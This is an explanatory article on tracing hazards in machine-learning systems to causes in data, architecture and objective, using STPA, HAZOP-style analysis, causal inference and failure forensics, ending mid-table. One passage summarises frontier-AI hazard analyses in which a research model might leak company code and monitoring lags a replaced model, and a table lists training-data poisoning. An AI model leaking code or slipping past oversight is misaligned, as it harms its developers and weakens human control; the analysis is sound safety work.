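# Tracing hazards in machine-learning systems to causes in data, architecture and objective

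## What hazards, levels and causes mean in a learned system

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. When a system containing such a model does something dangerous, the cause is often the data engineers collected, the structure they gave the model, or the goal they trained it to meet. Tracing the danger to its cause requires ideas from two older fields. Safety engineering provides terms for describing dangerous situations, and the theory of causation provides tests for telling a cause from a coincidence.

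In an invented example, a carmaker sells a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera films the road, a neural network (the detector) marks the people, vehicles and cyclists in each frame, and a controller applies the brakes when the detector marks something in the car's path. The system works by day but fails to brake for cyclists at night on unlit roads.

The engineers suspect three causes. The training data contain few cyclists at night, so the network had little chance to learn what one looks like in the dark. The network's early layers also shrink every image to save computing time, a step called downsampling, so a distant cyclist 16 pixels tall is only 2 pixels tall after three halvings. Finally, the loss function, the formula that scores the network's mistakes during training, penalizes every miss equally, whether the network overlooks a cyclist or a traffic cone.

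Identifying the cause of a hazard matters because different causes need different repairs. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a framework for setting requirements on machine-learning systems, separates changes to the data, the model, the system around the model and the requirements themselves. Filming more night scenes wastes money if the network discards the information about the cyclist before it can use what it learned.

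### Losses, hazards, failures and levels

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) derives hazards and their causes from a map of who or what controls what. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as harm to something that people with a stake in the system value, such as life, property or a mission. Here the loss is a cyclist's injury or death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. Here the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from a cyclist ahead. If the cyclist swerves clear, the hazard has occurred without the loss. The distinction helps separate what engineers can control from what they cannot. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city.

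A failure is a component's departure from what it should do. "The detector missed the cyclist" describes a failure, which is a possible cause of the hazard. The handbook lists confusing failures with hazards as a common mistake, because an analyst who writes "brake failure" into the list of hazards has already narrowed the search to the brakes. A hazard can also occur without a failure. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) stress that losses can come from interactions between components that all work properly. For example, the detector might report every cyclist within its specified half second and the controller might brake as designed, but the car could still stop too late because nobody had added the two delays together.

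Tracing the accident back to its origin involves four levels of description. The first is the system, which includes the car, the driver, the road and the brake controller. The second is the model as a component that takes in images and outputs detections. The third is the model's internals, which are its layers and the numbers that pass between them. The fourth is development, where people choose the data, architecture, objective and training procedure. An upstream cause belongs to this last level because developers set it, knowingly or not, before anyone drove the car.

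### How training fixes behaviour

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them, and passes the result to the next. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and a detector can have millions. Developers choose the architecture, meaning how many layers there are, how large they are and how they connect. Nobody chooses the parameters. They start at random values, and the training program then runs an image through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, computes a penalty, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It does this over and over. In symbols, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make

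$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ the correct answer for it, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the penalty for one image. The quantity as a whole is the objective. Engineers call $\ell$ a loss function, an unlucky name, since it has nothing to do with losses in the safety sense.

Each of the three possible causes corresponds to a part of this formula. The shortage of night-time cyclists is in the $x_i$, downsampling is part of $f$, and the equal treatment of misses is a property of $\ell$. If one image in ten thousand shows a cyclist at night, those images contribute one ten-thousandth of the terms, so training can make the average very low while the network misses every one of those cyclists. The causes also overlap. Including each night-time cyclist image ten times in the data favours the same parameters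 as multiplying the penalty for those images by ten, so one engineer may reasonably attribute a fault to the data while another attributes it to the objective.

Data, architecture and objective are not the only influences on a trained network. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes hyperparameters, which the user sets before training and the model does not learn from data. An example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. Another influence is the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator used to set the initial parameters and the order of the images. Changing only the seed gives a different network, and perhaps a different detection on a hard night-time frame.

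### Why operating records are not enough

In conventional hardware and software, investigators can usually use the record of a failure to find the fault that caused it. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes how a Milstar military satellite worth about $800 million ended up in a useless orbit in April 1999. Investigators traced the loss to one constant in the guidance software of the rocket's upper stage. An engineer assembling more than 700 constants had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476, the correct value recorded in a company memo. The wrong constant zeroed the vehicle's roll measurements, so the vehicle lost attitude control and used up its fuel in failed attempts to stabilize.

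Leveson thinks the explanation should also cover why several rounds of checking missed the error. So even for conventional software, a full explanation includes the development process. But the fault itself was in one place, and there was a correct value to compare it with.

No document specifies the correct value of each parameter in a learned detector. The car's log from the night of the accident contains a dark image, an empty list of detections and no brake command, and the engineers would expect the same log under any of the three suspected causes. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that operational failure data are normally enough to find root causes in systems without learned components, whereas the causes of a learned model's failures can lie in its architecture, its training or the collection of its data. Yet of the 31 hazard-analysis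 papers it surveyed, only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation.

### Cause as what changes under intervention

To call the scarcity of night images a cause of the missed cyclist is to claim that the detector would miss cyclists less often with more such images and nothing else changed. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it as overriding whatever normally sets one variable while leaving the other mechanisms as they were. An intervention affects what the variable influences, but not what normally influences it. In the entry's example of a gas grill, someone who sees a low flame can infer that the knob was probably turned down. If someone instead forces the flame low by other means, the meat still comes out rare, but the knob stays where it was and the low flame is no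 longer evidence of its position.

A causal graph records which variables influence which. For the braking case, a small one will do:

```
budget ──► night-time images ──┐
budget ──► downsampling ───────┤
loss function ─────────────────┼──► trained detector ──┐
seed ──────────────────────────┘                       ├──► missed cyclist ──► no braking
dark road, distant cyclist ────────────────────────────┘
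```

An arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first can change the second, for at least some setting of the other variables. A missing arrow is also a claim, namely that no such intervention would make a difference. The engineers could be wrong, for example, to leave out an arrow from the budget to the loss function in this graph.

The budget is there because of a trap. Suppose the carmaker has trained forty versions of the detector over the years, and the versions with few night images miss more cyclists. The data look guilty. But in lean years management cut the money for night filming and the money for computing together, so the versions with few night images also downsample most heavily. The budget is a confounder: it influences the suspected cause and, by way of downsampling, the failure too. What the engineers can read off their forty versions is

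$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{few night images}),$$

the share of failures among versions that happen to have few night images. What they need is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid do(\text{few night images})),$$

the share they would get by setting the number of night images themselves, whatever the budget. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation to keep the two apart. If downsampling does all the damage, the observed share rises as night images become scarcer while the share under intervention stays flat.

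An observed association can differ greatly from the effect of an intervention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. An observer would see migraines on about 65% of the days she eats a banana and 12% of the days she doesn't. But if an intervention determines whether she eats one, the chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way, so the banana has no effect on her migraines.

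Engineers can estimate the quantity under intervention by retraining the detector with more night images and the same downsampling, loss function and hyperparameters. Where retraining costs too much, they can compare only old versions that share the same downsampling, which blocks the confounding path through the budget. This works if the causal graph is correct and there is no other hidden common cause, provided the remaining versions still differ in their night images. Retraining also requires a choice between adding night images, which enlarges the dataset, and substituting them for daytime images, which removes daytime data. These are different interventions and may give different results, so "more night data" is not a well-defined cause until someone specifies the change.

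A counterfactual question concerns a change that nobody made, such as whether the detector would have seen this cyclist, on this night, if the data had been richer. The average effect of an intervention isn't enough to answer it. In an example from the encyclopedia, Ted was exposed to asbestos and has lung cancer. Among people like him, the cancer rate is 11% with exposure and 6% without. The probability that Ted would have stayed healthy without asbestos could then be anything from 45% to 100%. The lower bound is 5/11, because exposure must account for at least 5 of the 11 percentage points. It accounts for more if asbestos also prevents cancer in some people who would otherwise get it. Engineers are better placed than Ted's doctors because they can run the recorded frame through a retrained detector. They still need to retrain with several random seeds, since one retrained network may differ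 from the original by chance.

### When either of two causes is enough

The everyday way to test whether something caused a particular event is to ask whether the event would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which concern compensation for harm. The test gives the wrong answer when an event had more causes than it needed, because the event would still have happened if any one of them had been absent.

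Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives an example of overdetermination in which an arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and either alone would burn the forest down. If either one were absent, the forest would still burn, so neither counts as a cause under the test. In the braking case, suppose the night images are so few and the downsampling so heavy that either problem alone would make the detector miss the cyclist. One team adds night images and another reduces the downsampling. Neither sees any improvement, so the first team rules out data and the second rules out architecture.

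| Change | Either flaw alone is enough | The miss needs both flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | Miss | Miss |
| More night images | Miss | Detection |
| Lighter downsampling | Miss | Detection |
| Both changes | Detection | Detection |

The problem appears only in the run with both changes. Halpern's definition covers the fire by allowing a cause to have several parts. The cause is the smallest set of facts that would have to change together to change the outcome, here the match and the lightning. The definition also lets the analyst hold other variables at the values they actually took. This helps when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fixed, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw,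 so her throw counts as the cause.

The detector may be closer to the bottle example than to the fire example. If downsampling removes the cyclist in the early layers, the later layers' weakness at recognising night-time cyclists has no effect. If the engineers add a variable to the graph for whether the later layers failed on a cyclist who had reached them, and hold it at its actual value ("no"), downsampling alone is the cause. Without that variable, the two flaws share the blame. The verdict therefore depends on the level at which the engineers describe the model. Either way, the car will miss the next cyclist unless they fix both flaws. Halpern concedes that no definition of causation can be convincingly proved right, only shown to be useful.

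Exhaustive checking is possible for small graphs. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give the first algorithm that provably lists every cause of an event under Halpern's definition. In tests on randomly generated models with true-or-false variables, it was practical for up to 15 variables. That is ample for a graph of development choices, but a graph of parameters is far too large.

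### Before deployment and after an event

Halpern separates general causation ("smoking causes lung cancer") from actual causation ("David's smoking caused David's cancer"). Safety work needs both. Before deployment, analysts start from a hazard they can foresee and ask which development choices could cause it. STPA serves this purpose. After an accident, investigators ask a counterfactual question about that one event, using one version of the model and whatever the car recorded. The *STPA Handbook* names a related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), for this.

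A forward-looking analysis can identify possible causes without access to the model. Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to the risk scores that doctors and pharmacists in many US states consult before supplying certain drugs. Using public manuals and published research, they noticed that the states' programmes aim to prevent overdoses, while the score's objective targets drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. They concluded that targeting diversion could make overdoses worse. This kind of analysis does not measure how much harm each possible cause does.

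Relying on past events alone is risky. Leveson reports that before the Milstar launch, quality-assurance engineers ranked each activity in their risk analysis by how often it had caused trouble on earlier flights. Entering constants by hand had never caused trouble, so the engineers rated it low risk and checked only that the form had the right signatures.

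## Mapping a hazard down to model layers and development steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, in which a person or device gives commands, receives information about the result, and has to keep the system within safe limits. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, even if nothing has broken. Engineers can apply STPA before any accident has happened, but the standard method does not examine the inside of a learned model. Several newer methods extend the analysis to the network's layers and the steps of its development.

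### STPA on the braking case

Leveson and Thomas (2018), who developed STPA, divide it into four steps. In the first, analysts write down the losses and hazards. For the braking system, a short list might be:

- L-1: death or injury of someone outside the car
- L-2: death or injury of someone inside the car
- H-1: the car does not keep a safe distance from a cyclist or other object ahead [L-1, L-2]
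- H-2: the car brakes hard when nothing is in its path [L-1, L-2]

The brackets link each hazard to the losses it can cause, so readers can trace any later finding back to a harm. H-2 is on the list because a car that braked at every shadow would avoid H-1 but cause pile-ups. Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from objects ahead". Analysts can add a fallback that requires the system to detect when the gap is too small and act to prevent a collision.

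In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up.

```
driver
  │ switch on or off, override        ▲ warnings
  ▼                                   │
brake controller
  │ brake command                     ▲ speed; detections from camera and detector
  ▼                                   │
brakes, car and the road ahead
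```

The detector is part of the feedback path, like a sensor, and gives no commands. The controller uses the feedback to maintain a process model, which is its current estimate of the thing it controls. Here the estimate covers whether anything is in the car's path and how fast the gap is closing. An arrow means only that a route exists for the command or the feedback. The command may still fail to arrive, and the feedback may be wrong.

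The third step is to identify the circumstances in which each command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call each such case an unsafe control action and distinguish four types.

| Type | Braking example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not command braking when a cyclist is in the car's path and the gap is closing | H-1 |
| Given | The controller commands hard braking when nothing is in the car's path | H-2 |
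| Given too early, too late or out of order | The controller commands braking too late to stop short of the cyclist | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes while the gap is still closing | H-1 |

Leveson and Thomas hold that these four types are provably complete, though some have sub-cases. Braking too weakly, for instance, falls under "given". They also require each entry to describe the true state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it. "The controller does not brake when it wrongly registers a clear road" would be a mistake, because it builds one cause into the description and hides the others. An entry stays in the table even if there is a backup, such as a driver who might brake in time, because STPA is a worst-case analysis.

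In the fourth step, analysts look for causal scenarios, which the handbook calls loss scenarios. Some explain why the controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. Others explain how a correct command could fail to take effect, for example because a valve sticks. For the first row of the table, the analysts consider four possible causes: a physical failure of the controller, a flaw in its algorithm, an unsafe instruction from another controller, or a wrong process model. Suppose they investigate the last and find that the process model showed a clear road because the detector had reported nothing.

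Leveson and Thomas require the analyst to go further and find what makes the feedback bad, since nobody can prevent it otherwise. In their main example, an aircraft's automatic brake unit fails to brake on landing because it registers the plane as still in the air. They trace this error to physical causes. On a wet runway, the wheels can slide over the water and turn too slowly to indicate a touchdown, and in a crosswind, the sensors that detect the ground can disagree.

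For a wheel sensor, the analysis can reasonably end there, because engineers know how one works. For a learned detector, the same list of explanations covers a dirty lens, a loose cable or a loss of power, but not the shortage of night-time cyclists in the data, the heavy downsampling or the loss function that treats every miss alike. The analysis records all three only as "the sensor did not report the cyclist."

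The scenarios still lead to requirements. For example, the detector might have to report a cyclist 60 metres away on an unlit road in at least 99 of 100 trials. Another requirement might limit the car's speed at night so that it can stop within the distance its headlights light up. This second requirement protects the cyclist regardless of why the detector missed them.

The lists of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions, which can produce 80 unsafe control actions (one of each of the four types per control action) and 320 loss scenarios (four per unsafe control action).

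### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

Two older methods analyze accidents as the result of component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers consider each component in turn and work out how it could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work back through the failures that could combine to produce it, joining them with AND and OR. They can then assign each failure a probability and calculate the probability of the accident. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. The failures must also occur at random, at a rate engineers can estimate. A corroding tank or a hydraulic brake line meets these conditions closely enough for the older methods to suffice.

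A learned detector badly violates the first condition. Suppose it misses a cyclist in one frame out of ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing ten frames in a row would be one in ten billion. But a cyclist who is too dark for the detector in one frame is probably too dark in the next, so the real chance could be close to one in ten. Interactions between components also cause accidents. Leveson and Thomas describe how the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensor noise was expected, and the software met its requirements.

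Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found more scenarios than the older methods, including all those the older methods found, at much lower cost. Their evidence comes partly from presentations at workshops devoted to STPA, and others disagree about the cost. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and a poor fit for fast-moving software teams.

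### HILLS: guide words at three levels

Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team of experts divides a plant into nodes, each with a function, and combines the properties of each node with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". For example, combining "no" with "flow" gives "no flow", and the team discusses what could stop the flow and what would happen next. The guide words prompt the team to consider deviations they would otherwise overlook.

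*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to systems with learned components, as a method called HILLS. Analysts run HAZOP once at each of three levels. The system level covers hardware, software and the data links between them. The ML-lifecycle level covers development steps such as collecting and labelling data, choosing hyperparameters and deploying the model. The inner-ML level covers the network itself. Analysts treat each layer as a node if the network has up to five layers, and group layers into blocks by function if it has more.

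Some of the guide words are new, and some of the old ones needed new meanings. "Less", for example, used to refer to water in a pipe. The braking examples below are invented.

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | In the braking case |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The labelling rules do not cover half-hidden cyclists |
| Less | A smaller amount of data | Few images of cyclists at night |
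| More | A large amount of data | Thousands of near-identical daytime frames |
| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value | A labeller marks a cyclist as a pedestrian |
| Invalid | Invalid data, possibly in conflict with another component | The camera's format differs from the one the detector expects |
| Incomplete | Incomplete data value | A frame arrives with rows missing |
| Perturbed | Data altered by an outside attacker | An attacker plants doctored images in the training set |
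| Incapable | Data that nobody can label | A cyclist too dark for the labeller to outline |

The last row shows how guide words can help an engineer find a problem they might miss by thinking only about the number of images. If the labeller can't see the cyclist and leaves the image unmarked, training treats that part of the image as empty road and pushes the detector to ignore similar patches. Collecting more night images could then make the detector worse.

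Qi and colleagues apply HILLS to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find a dock. One hazard is an erratic trajectory that takes the vehicle into an unsafe area. At the system level, the guide word "no" gives the deviation "no action", in which the vehicle does nothing and the current pushes it around. One cause is a camera that sends no data. They also list misclassification by the network as a cause when the vehicle crashes or fails to turn away from an obstacle.

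To explain the misclassification, they move down to the lifecycle level, where the node "labelling" and the guide word "wrong" give "wrong label". People make mistakes when labelling, and the wrong labels lead to low prediction accuracy. They call low accuracy a latent hazard because it can't hurt anyone until the network controls something. They suggest checking the labels and requiring a minimum accuracy on critical objects. At the inner level, the node is feature extraction, the part of the network that picks out useful patterns. An unsuitable kernel size (the kernel is the small window a layer slides over the image) causes "wrong extracting", and too few layers cause "imprecise extracting". Both lead to wrong outputs. The remedy for too few layers is a deeper network.

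The weak point is how one level connects to the next. Qi and colleagues suggest that analysts look for a causal link where the same guide word appears at two levels, as in "no action" and "no localisation". In the chain above, this rule would link "wrong label" to "wrong extracting", but it would miss the step from "no action" to either of them. Qi and colleagues concede that the rule works only in the ideal case of identical words, since two people can describe the same deviation differently. They also sketch a Bayesian network for the links, but its probabilities are only illustrative. For now, analysts connect the levels using their own knowledge.

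Analysts may not need all three levels. HILLS assumes that repairs are easier at higher levels, so analysts can stop once they have dealt with every hazard at one level. For the carmaker, adding radar, which does not depend on daylight, might be easier than redesigning the detector.

### DeepSTPA: from the missing brake signal into the layers

A year later, Qi and colleagues made a similar extension to STPA. They surveyed 31 earlier papers and found that 2 modelled development. All 31 treated a component as the smallest unit of analysis, so none looked inside the network. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds two sets of control loops to the control structure. One set covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with developers as the controllers and their design choices as the control actions. The other represents the layers of the network, each passing its output to the next.

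They tried it on a different automatic emergency braking system from the one with the cyclist. In this system, the learned component decides when to brake. It learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each. The program uses a deep Q-network, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each available action $a$ in a situation $s$. This value is the total future reward expected after taking that action. The program then takes the action with the highest estimate.

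The trace begins when the braking component does not provide the correct action signal, an unsafe control action that ordinary STPA can find. Ordinary STPA cannot trace the hazard further into the component, but DeepSTPA finds two candidate causes inside the component and two in its development.

The first candidate is a convolutional layer whose kernel size or stride is too large, so that the layer extracts too little information. The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. If the input is $n_{\text{in}}$ pixels tall, the output has height

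$$n_{\text{out}}=\left\lfloor\frac{n_{\text{in}}+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1,$$

where $k$ is the kernel size, $s$ the stride and $p$ the number of blank pixels added at each edge. With $k=3$, $p=1$ and $s=2$, each layer halves the height, which is the downsampling that left the distant cyclist 2 pixels tall. With a stride of 1 the cyclist stays at 16 pixels. So the part about stride is easy to confirm on paper. The part about kernel size is more doubtful. A kernel of 7 with 3 blank pixels at each edge and a stride of 1 also leaves the cyclist 16 pixels tall, and whether it blurs away detail depends on the multipliers that training gives it.

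The second candidate is a gap between the estimated and the true Q-values. Suppose the true values are −2 for braking and −10 for coasting. If the network overestimates both by 5, to 3 and −5, the car still brakes. If it estimates braking correctly but puts coasting at −1, the car coasts into the obstacle. An error in the values is therefore dangerous only when it changes which action has the highest estimated value, so the average size of the error may well be the wrong thing to measure.

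Qi and colleagues name two candidate causes in development, a wrong hyperparameter setting and an incomplete reward function. A reward function may be incomplete because developers penalize the most obvious failure and forget a secondary goal. If they penalize collisions but not near misses, for example, nothing in the reward function discourages the program from passing within a few centimetres of a cyclist. More accurate Q-values would not help, because they would be accurate estimates of the wrong quantity.

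For the Q-value error, the study lists causal scenarios and requirements. The scenarios include poor generalization to new situations, too little exploration of alternative actions during training, and rewards too rare to learn from. The requirements include more varied training data, extra reward signals, and "experience replay", which means storing past experiences and training on them again. These are standard techniques in reinforcement learning, and the study's description of training already includes a replay buffer, which stores those experiences. None of the requirements has a threshold that a test could check, unlike the requirement in the detector example, which specified 99 trials out of 100.

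DeepSTPA also applies STPA's terms more broadly than Leveson and Thomas define them. By their definitions, the developer's decision to set a stride of 2 could be a control action, but the stride itself is a cause, not a command that somebody gives in a particular context. The distinction matters in practice because the four types of unsafe control action work well on decisions ("the developer changes the stride too late to retrain") and poorly on numbers inside a network.

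### RL-STPA: phases and perturbations in place of a diagram

Some learned controllers are a single network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands. They have no separate detector or planner, so an analyst has few components to show in a control diagram. For these controllers, *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) drops the diagram and divides the mission into phases, then uses experiments on the trained controller in each phase to find where it becomes unsafe.

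The example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Its flight phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The four types of unsafe control action still apply to obstacle avoidance: the drone may fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late, or react too weakly. Perturbation tests then change the conditions step by step. The tests can include noisy sensors, slow motors and poor visibility, but the published table covers wind.

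The success rates below come from Senczyszyn and colleagues, who flew 20 episodes per condition. The last column adds the 95% Wilson confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result.

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 76–99% |
| 9 | 55% | 34–74% |
| 18 | 40% | 22–61% |

The success rate clearly falls from light to medium wind, but the difference between 55% and 40% is three flights out of 20 and could be chance. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. That limit is based on 19 successes in 20 flights, which would not be surprising even if the drone's true failure rate were one in five.

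The success rate also omits a hazard. With one tree and no wind, the drone completed every flight but came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. Violating that distance is the first hazard on the paper's list. In STPA terms, the hazard occurred without the loss, so an analyst who counted only crashes would have missed it.

These tests vary the wind directly, so they are good evidence that wind causes the failures. They are much weaker evidence about why the drone fails in wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues think that training exposed the drone to too little disturbance. They added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and changed the reward to penalize flying too close to obstacles, but they do not report how the retrained drone performed. Even a large improvement would leave the cause uncertain, because they changed the training conditions and the objective together.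 They also say that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures, and that causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited.

### Development teams and frontier models

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, extend STPA to include the people who build and use a model. They applied it to three systems: a linear regression that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. For each system they drew three control diagrams, with separate diagrams for different stages of development and use. In such a diagram, a data-collection team can be the controller and the dataset the thing it controls. They drew on this work to write guidelines called PHASE.

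This brings in causes that a diagram of the car would leave out. In the sepsis case, the people who process the data might choose the wrong clinical variables as inputs. In the text-to-image case, developers often train on a dataset that another group collected at a different time, with no feedback between the two groups. The carmaker could have the same problem. If the team that films the roads never hears which cyclists the detector misses, it will keep filming the same streets at the same hours.

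Rismani and colleagues also group unsafe control actions by origin: component malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and poor coordination between teams. They add a loss scenario that fixed machinery does not have, in which retraining or wider use changes what the model does faster than anyone updates the safeguards. A component's role can also change with how it is used. If a hospital requires its doctors to act on the sepsis alarm, the alarm becomes a controller.

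PHASE draws no boundaries inside the model, because STPA places boundaries where someone has control, and the developers consulted said they could neither see nor control much of what a model learns. Qi and colleagues argue for analysing the model's individual layers, because locating a cause in a layer makes it easier to fix. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different things. Developers choose a layer's stride and can change it, so the stride belongs in a control diagram. They don't choose what the layer learns to respond to, and finding that out requires measuring the trained network because a diagram can't show it.

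Analyses of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also do not trace hazards into the network itself. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined a language model that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. One unsafe control action is that the safeguards team waits too long to shut the system down. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They also found that a stop command could come too late, either because approval is slow or because the warning is slow to reach the person who can act.

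They also found that when a company replaces a model, the new one can immediately behave differently while the monitoring around it is still tuned to the old one. The carmaker's retrained detector, for example, might find more cyclists but report lower confidence in each. If nobody adjusts the controller's braking threshold, the car could brake for fewer cyclists even though the detector finds more of them.

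Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP but decided against them. Fault trees need an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. FMEA examines parts one at a time. HAZOP assumes that each node has a clear design intent. This last objection also applies to the innermost level of HILLS. "Wrong extracting" means a departure from correct extraction, but nobody has written down what a given layer should extract, so the team has no standard for comparison.

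### The value of an untested list

There is little evidence that these methods find true causes. Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on six attributes, using their own ratings. They rated DeepSTPA as covering hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA as covering them "partially", and they rated DeepSTPA high on cost and difficulty and STPA low. They call the result unsurprising because a diagram with more control actions gives more unsafe control actions, but adding irrelevant boxes to a diagram would also do that. They did not test the methods on a failure whose cause was already known, or count how many of the additional candidates were false leads.

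The other studies have similar gaps. Rismani and colleagues checked their hazards against published research and with experts, which tests whether a hazard is plausible. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They present their hazards as unranked candidates and have not confirmed that any occurs in practice. None of the studies tests whether changing a suspected upstream cause makes the hazard less frequent.

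Language models have made it quick and cheap to produce candidate hazards and unsafe control actions. Hong and colleagues used one to run the early steps of STPA on an app that recommends hiking trails. In a few minutes, and for less than two dollars, it suggested 1,159 hazards for 145 losses, which they merged into 50. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), an automated tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system with models from five vendors. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type, and the language model has to fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This ensures that the table is complete, but the entries may still be wrong. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools, without safeguards, cite safety standards that do not exist and write constraints too vague to test.

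A pilot study at Google, cited by Mylius, suggests that a list can be worth making before anyone has proved which items on it are right. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. If they had done so at the start, the company would probably have avoided at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, and the study did not concern a learned model.

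Many safeguards do not depend on the exact cause of a hazard. A car that slows down on unlit roads is safer whether the detector lacks data, resolution or a sensible loss function. Hong and colleagues came up with 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each of their hazards, including measures that would make the harm less severe if the hazard occurred anyway. The cause matters more for requirements that alter the network. "Use deeper layers", for example, means a redesign and a new training run, and the money is wasted if the labels were at fault.

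Engineers can also use a list to decide which tests to run first, because each candidate cause should produce different failures. If the training data contains too few cyclists in the dark, the detector should miss large, nearby cyclists at night and find small, distant ones by day. If downsampling is the cause, it should miss the small, distant ones even at noon. If the cause is a loss function that gives cyclists no special weight, the detector should do no better on cyclists than on traffic cones of the same size, brightness and frequency in the training data. The carmaker can check all three predictions on recorded images before it pays for any retraining.

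## Narrowing an observed failure to a component or a change

After an accident, many components could be the cause, but investigators can narrow the search considerably before looking inside the network. They usually save the evidence first, then reproduce the failure, replace one component at a time until it stops, and compare the last version that worked with the first that didn't.

### Saving the evidence and repeating the failure

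*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it decays. The values in the processor's memory disappear first, sometimes within seconds, because the next request may overwrite them. The context window is next. It is the full text a language model receives for one request, including the developer's standing instructions and any documents the software has fetched. Unless the operator logs this text, it usually disappears with the request. Logs last longer, and the trained parameters and training data last longest. Investigators should first collect the fastest-decaying evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would be more informative.

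For the braking system, investigators would save the full-quality camera frames, the detector's outputs, the controller's estimate of the road ahead and the exact software version before the car installs its next update. Then they would run the frames through the same version again. If the detector misses the cyclist again, they have a repeatable test. If it finds the cyclist, something they did not preserve must have mattered, such as a delay in the car's computer or a frame that arrived damaged.

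Many language models generate text partly at random, so a failure may occur in only some runs. If it occurs in one run out of five, a single clean run after a change is weak evidence that the change worked, because four out of five runs would be clean anyway. If the change had no effect, the chance of getting only clean runs drops below 5% after 14 runs ($0.8^{14}\approx0.044$), so investigators need at least that many in a row to meet that threshold.

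### Replacing one component at a time

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) has paid the same invoice twice. Investigators replace one part of the system, keep everything else fixed and run the task again.

| Replacement | If the second payment stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Input: a clearer request from the user | The original wording contributed | The failure does not need unclear wording |
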